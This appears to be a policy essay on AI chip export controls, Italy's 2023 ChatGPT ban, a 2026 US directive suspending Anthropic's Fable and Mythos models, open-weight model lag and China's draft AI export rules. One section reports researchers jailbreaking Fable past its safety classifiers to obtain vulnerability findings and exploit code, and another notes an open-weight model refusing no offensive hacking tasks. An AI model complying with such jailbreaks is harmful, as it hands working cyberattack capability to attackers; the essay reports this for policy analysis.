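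The first two sources mean that the chip controls leaked. The third means that even controls that worked perfectly might not have kept Chinese models far behind. Serving a model to hundreds of millions of users also takes far more chips than training it once, so a shortage may show up first in slow or rationed service and fewer experiments, while the best published model still scores well.

Parekh estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by three to six months so far. The new rule on rented chips, and steps by American AI companies against distillation, may lengthen this lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says it could reach nine months.

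Huawei's chips so far seem able to replace Nvidia's for only some AI work. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on them. According to Epoch AI, it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because the work divides into many small requests and a failure interrupts only some of them. Huawei designed both versions of its Ascend 950 mainly for running models, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers are using more domestic chips.

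Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese developers still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Huawei's software is less reliable than Nvidia's, which makes its chips harder to use than their specifications suggest.

### Buying years or paying for a rival

Supporters of the controls argue that even a temporary delay is worthwhile, because AI is improving so fast that a few years' lead could be decisive. The evidence about hardware favors their case. Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

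Nvidia's lead over Huawei can grow even while Huawei improves. Both companies can put more dies in a package and stack them, but Nvidia starts with dies that hold about twice as many transistors for their size. Supporters of the controls add that China was determined to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so selling it more chips would help its AI companies now without persuading the government to abandon that plan. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 once it was available again, which supports this argument.

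Critics reply that the controls gave Huawei a large group of skilled customers with no better choice, which subsidies could not do. In an essay for CEPA, a research institute in Washington, James Lewis argues that American controls have repeatedly created competitors. When the United States stopped exporting satellites and their parts to China, European companies developed their own parts and advertised them as free of American controls. When it refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built an industry that now exports them. Lewis expects chip controls to strengthen China's AI and chip industry in the same way.

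The software argument is the most worrying for supporters of the controls. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults in it. Epoch AI, which is sceptical that Huawei can catch up, accepts that Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei, and that they have more reason to try while Nvidia's chips are scarce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was campaigning to sell more chips in China, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Customers that have rewritten their programs for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia.

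Not all of Lewis's examples fit, however. European companies already knew how to make satellite parts, and a drone has no component as hard to replace as an EUV machine. He also says that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the encryption controls ended, but the evidence for this is limited to a few firms such as Brokat. The outcome for chips depends mainly on whether and how soon China can build advanced lithography machines. The controls will have gained the US more than a decade if this takes until the mid-2030s, but if it takes only a few years, they will have guaranteed a market for the new machines.

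Wolf takes a position between these two. He thinks that controls last when other producing countries share them, and that these countries will join only if they believe their own security is at stake. The chip controls support his view so far. Their strongest part is the one that the Netherlands and Japan also adopted, while the United States has had to revise its limits on finished chips almost every year.

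### Pressure on the restriction

The controls have cost American companies many billions of dollars in sales, though less than the size of the Chinese market might suggest. China, including Hong Kong, provided about $17 billion, or 13 per cent, of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. Nvidia has had more demand than it could meet, so it could sell other customers much of what China would have bought, whereas the computer companies that fought the encryption controls could not easily replace the customers they lost. If demand for Nvidia's chips fell, the company's objections would probably carry more weight.

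China can also restrict exports that other countries depend on. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and in October 2025 it announced strict controls on exporting them. The next month, China suspended the new controls, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* gives 9 November 2026 as the end of the American suspension. The exchange did not include the chip limits themselves, but it showed that China could respond to American restrictions with damaging ones of its own.

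American allies also have business interests in China. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix own memory factories there, and Introl reports that they now need annual American licences to send equipment to those factories. The licences give the United States leverage over both companies, but they also give South Korea a reason to want machines that need no American permission.

Congress wants stricter controls than the president does. In July 2026 lawmakers added three measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compares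 the two versions.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding the chip measures to the defense bill for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to add them. One of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200, which the administration may still license.

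Congress had not passed the final bill by 4 December. If Congress passes it, the president will be unable to trade away the limit on Blackwell chips in talks with China, much as the defence act of 1997 kept President Clinton from dropping the limits on supercomputers.

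## National restrictions on AI models in Italy and the United States

Chip controls limit the hardware companies can use to build AI models. Italy and the United States have also restricted finished models, in each case taking a leading model offline. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT and the American directive against two Anthropic models in 2026 each lasted less than a month and ended after the company made concessions.

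### Hosted models and downloadable ones

A trained model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, that a computer combines with a user's text to work out a reply. The best American models are *hosted*, which means the weights stay on the company's servers and customers send their questions over the internet. The company can cut off one customer, one country or everybody within hours. It can also block dangerous requests and keep records of who made them. Tech Policy Press points out that the weights of these models never leave US territory, even when people abroad use them.

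Other developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads an *open-weight* model can run, copy and alter it on their own computers, and nobody can take it back. The same was true of the encryption program PGP once it had spread abroad. Safeguards also become optional. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the testers' offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

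On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores that week. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, so an Italian company could keep running R1 on its own servers. The authority's 2023 order against ChatGPT had much more force because ChatGPT had no downloadable version at the time.

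### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the authority, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found several breaches of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no legal basis for gathering so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. Ten days earlier, a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's chats and some subscribers' payment details.

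OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March and refunded its Italian subscribers. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the Garante's order disproportionate. In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. By then OpenAI had posted a fuller notice about its use of personal data, given Europeans a form to keep their data out of training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. It said it could not correct false statements about people, but had offered to delete them.

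The Garante's stated aim was to make OpenAI obey privacy law, not to keep Italians from using AI. The order at least partly achieved that aim, and some of OpenAI's concessions applied across Europe.

OpenAI probably gave way because it was worried about the rest of Europe. By mid-April 2023, Spain had opened its own investigation and the EU's data protection authorities had formed a joint task force. OpenAI's Italian sales were too small to explain its decision. When the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, OpenAI said it would appeal and complained that the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which puts that revenue at less than €1 million.

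Italy could act alone because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time, so any national authority in the EU could act. When a company has a European headquarters, the authority of the country where that headquarters is located normally leads. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data in February 2024, and since then Italy has been much less able to issue such an order by itself.

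### What Italian programmers lost

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the order to estimate how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. They collected data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, on the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in output in Italy after the order with the change in the other countries, the method Furman and colleagues had applied to stem cell papers.

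Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, in Italy with those in a weighted mix of other countries as a stand-in. Interest in tools for getting round the block rose significantly, so the first substitute was available within days. One Italian developer put up a site called PizzaGPT, which passed questions to OpenAI's model through the company's interface for programmers.

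A fall of half is hard to believe as a measure of ChatGPT's value, since the service was only four months old. Some of the lost time probably went into finding a way round the block, and two days is a short period to measure. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same economists, used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found a more mixed result. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the order, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks.

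These results are from 2023, when programmers copied ChatGPT's suggestions into their work by hand. Leading models now do much of the programming themselves, so a country that cut off access to one could suffer far larger losses.

### The directive on Fable and Mythos

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests.

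Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials explained separately that they had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, from a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

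Lawfare, a site on national security law, reported both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests every model the company tried could reproduce the one exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

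Some observers suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, to hold back a new model as well. Hostility to Anthropic may have affected how harshly the government acted, but it does not fully explain the government's actions.

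### Passports instead of addresses

Italy's order applied to people in Italy, so OpenAI could comply by blocking Italian internet addresses. The American directive was based on nationality and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Internet addresses don't show citizenship, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check it, so on the evening of 12 June it switched off both models for everyone.

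Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that a rule like this locks most American AI engineers out of their own companies' best models. Their evidence is that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. Their claim overstates the rule's reach, because the directive did not apply to the many people born abroad who have become citizens or permanent residents. The directive still affected enough people to disrupt the work of any leading laboratory.

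The restriction's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. The department had also earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

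The government could answer that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. According to the essay, ordinary software is a close parallel. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and the government withdrew the directive a week later.

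### Why the directive ended

The government first eased the controls on 26 June, when it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls altogether in a letter to Anthropic, and Fable returned the next day.

Lutnick wrote in the letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials expanded early access to future models that advance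 the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and it set aside staff and computing power for government testing.

The directive may have ended because it was failing, because it cost too much, or because the government had what it wanted. Each explanation has some merit.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the directive could not have kept the capability described in the Amazon report from foreigners, who already had access to it through Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5. But it did stop foreigners from using Fable and Mythos at all for 18 days, and no source at the time named a downloadable model that matched Mythos at hacking.

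The costs were plainly high. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, mocked a government that would sell advanced chips to China while keeping the British away from American models. But most of the immediate cost fell on Anthropic, which had hundreds of millions of users and a recent valuation of $965 billion, and had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. This gave the company a strong reason to settle quickly. The makers of encryption software had needed years of lobbying to persuade the government, and 18 days left little time for that.

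The government's statements support the third explanation. Sacks had said publicly that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that the government could lift the control, according to InfoQ (2026), and that is roughly what happened. It is harder to judge how much the government gained, because Anthropic had already been working with federal testers for nearly two years and says its commitments partly reflect that earlier work. The new classifier was a real change, and so was the promise to work with the government on future releases, if officials hold the company to it.

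The directive lasted only very briefly as an export control, but it did extract concessions from one company, much as the Garante's order had.

### Permission to release a model

The directive also affected companies that had received no letter. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers show the government their most capable models before release. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 model but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release.

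Conner (2026) calls this a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. The administration had finished the details of the voluntary framework in August but had not published them. Outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, lays out the sequence of events and argues that no company can treat a request as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The center often criticizes the president, but it also accepts that a government may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, and it wants Congress to write the rules for doing so.

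*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the White House does not approve releases, although two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding who could have the newest models. OpenAI did agree to the delay, which lasted only 12 days.

An informal practice may well last longer than the directive did, because a court cannot easily strike down an unpublished rule and trading partners have no text to complain about. But the practice depends on companies believing that the government would use export controls again. If a company refused a request and won in court on the grounds set out in the Harvard essay, the practice could end quickly.

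### How far downloadable models lag

A restriction on hosted American models denies foreigners little once they can download an equally good model. The time until then is a first estimate of how long the restriction could matter.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* collect similar estimates for general ability and for hacking.

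| Ability | Period or model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
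| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The lag is about three months for general ability and six or seven months for hacking, the ability that led to the June directive. The two sets of cybersecurity figures come from different tests, so they do not show whether the hacking lag is narrowing or widening.

On 23 October the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Kimi scored 55 on a widely used index of general ability, while Fable 5.1, the successor to the Fable 5 model that the government had restricted, scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If the directive had stayed in force, a foreigner could, in less than five months, have downloaded a model that scored higher than Fable 5. An American alternative took slightly longer. Counting back 177 days from Raschka's date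 of 3 December gives 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's downloadable Ergo appears to have about matched it.

### Why the lag is only a rough guide

A restriction can stop working well before a downloadable model matches the restricted one. People who lose access may be able to switch immediately to another company's hosted model, as they could with GPT-5.5 in June. They can also use a Chinese service before its developer publishes the weights, or hide their location, as Italians did. The restriction may also help competing models. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as free of borders, and that the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as carrying no risk of export controls. Neither company could have trained a leading model so quickly in response, so the directive can have influenced only the timing and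 the advertising. Still, foreign businesses that had just lost access to Fable had good reason to take that advertising seriously.

These businesses already had plenty of alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61 per cent of traffic among its top models in 2026. The shift across the whole market was probably smaller, since many large customers buy directly from American companies instead of going through OpenRouter.

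In other circumstances a restriction can matter for much longer than the lag, because defenders can use the time to repair software. Mythos had found 23,019 problems by June, 6,202 of them serious or critical, according to InfoQ. Any that programmers fix before attackers get an equally good model stay fixed, but the repairs have to reach users. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox browser fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

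A government could also restrict every new model as it appeared. Foreigners would then always be behind by the length of the lag, even though no single restriction would matter for longer than that. Tighter limits on chips and distillation could lengthen the lag. The estimates also start from a model's public release, so they leave out the stronger models that the leading American companies have not released. They also don't account for the hardware needed to run a very large downloaded model.

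### China's draft export controls

The lag depends heavily on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights, and China's government has moved towards deciding whether they can. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, app or programming interface.

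China's approach is nearly the reverse of the American directive, which restricted the use of a model whose weights stayed in the United States. China would let foreigners use its hosted models but control the transfer of the models themselves. This rule is easier to enforce because a company can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall a transferred one. It would also let Chinese companies keep their foreign customers.

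Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and the draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Those exports would still need a license, so the government might be able to delay the next Kimi or GLM model. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

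If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, the lag for general ability would roughly double at first, from 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) to 177 days (Amazon Ergo), so American restrictions on hosted models would matter for longer. China has reasons to prevent this, since its open models have attracted users whom its hosted services might not have reached.

### Whether strict rules drive AI companies abroad

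In the essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes much of the reasoning behind the claim, often made by opponents of AI regulation, that a country with strict rules will lose its developers to countries with lax ones. Abiri argues that governments are giving up safety rules for a lead that lasts only months, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Abiri also says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD.

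The first argument fits the short lag of open-weight models, but the second is weaker. A limit on car exhaust created demand for a different kind of car, while a safety test for AI models does not obviously create demand for anything except testing. Private investment in AI was also far larger in the United States in 2024 than in the EU, which regulates AI more strictly. This is little evidence that rules attract investment, though it does not prove that they repel it, because American capital markets and cloud companies were already ahead before either had AI laws.

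There are more known examples of AI companies threatening to leave a market because of regulation than of companies leaving. In May 2023, a month after the Italian order ended, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and in September OpenAI announced an office in Dublin. Mistral, France's leading AI developer, was founded in Paris in spring 2023 and stayed after the EU adopted the act. China's AI industry grew quickly even though companies there must pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the process by the end of 2025. But Chinese companies cannot easily leave their home market, so their example is weaker evidence of what American or European companies would do.

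EU rules also give companies little reason to move. They apply to anyone who serves customers in the EU, so a developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have to follow them or give up its European sales. Companies have more often delayed or withheld products in the EU than moved away. Google launched its Bard chatbot there months later than in the United States, and in 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. These decisions limited European users' access to the products, but neither involved moving a laboratory to another country.

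An export restriction, such as the June directive, applies to the developer wherever its customers are, so the developer would have more reason to move. Moving would also be harder, because sending an existing model's weights to a new foreign headquarters would probably count as an export. People can leave more easily than companies. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry quoted by Kahn, predicted that the directive would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home, but eighteen days was too short to test that.

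The clearest example of a company relocating is Manus, which makes AI agents and moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, reportedly in part because American rules discouraged investment in Chinese AI companies. Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese export controls, so the move had not put Manus beyond the reach of Chinese regulators.
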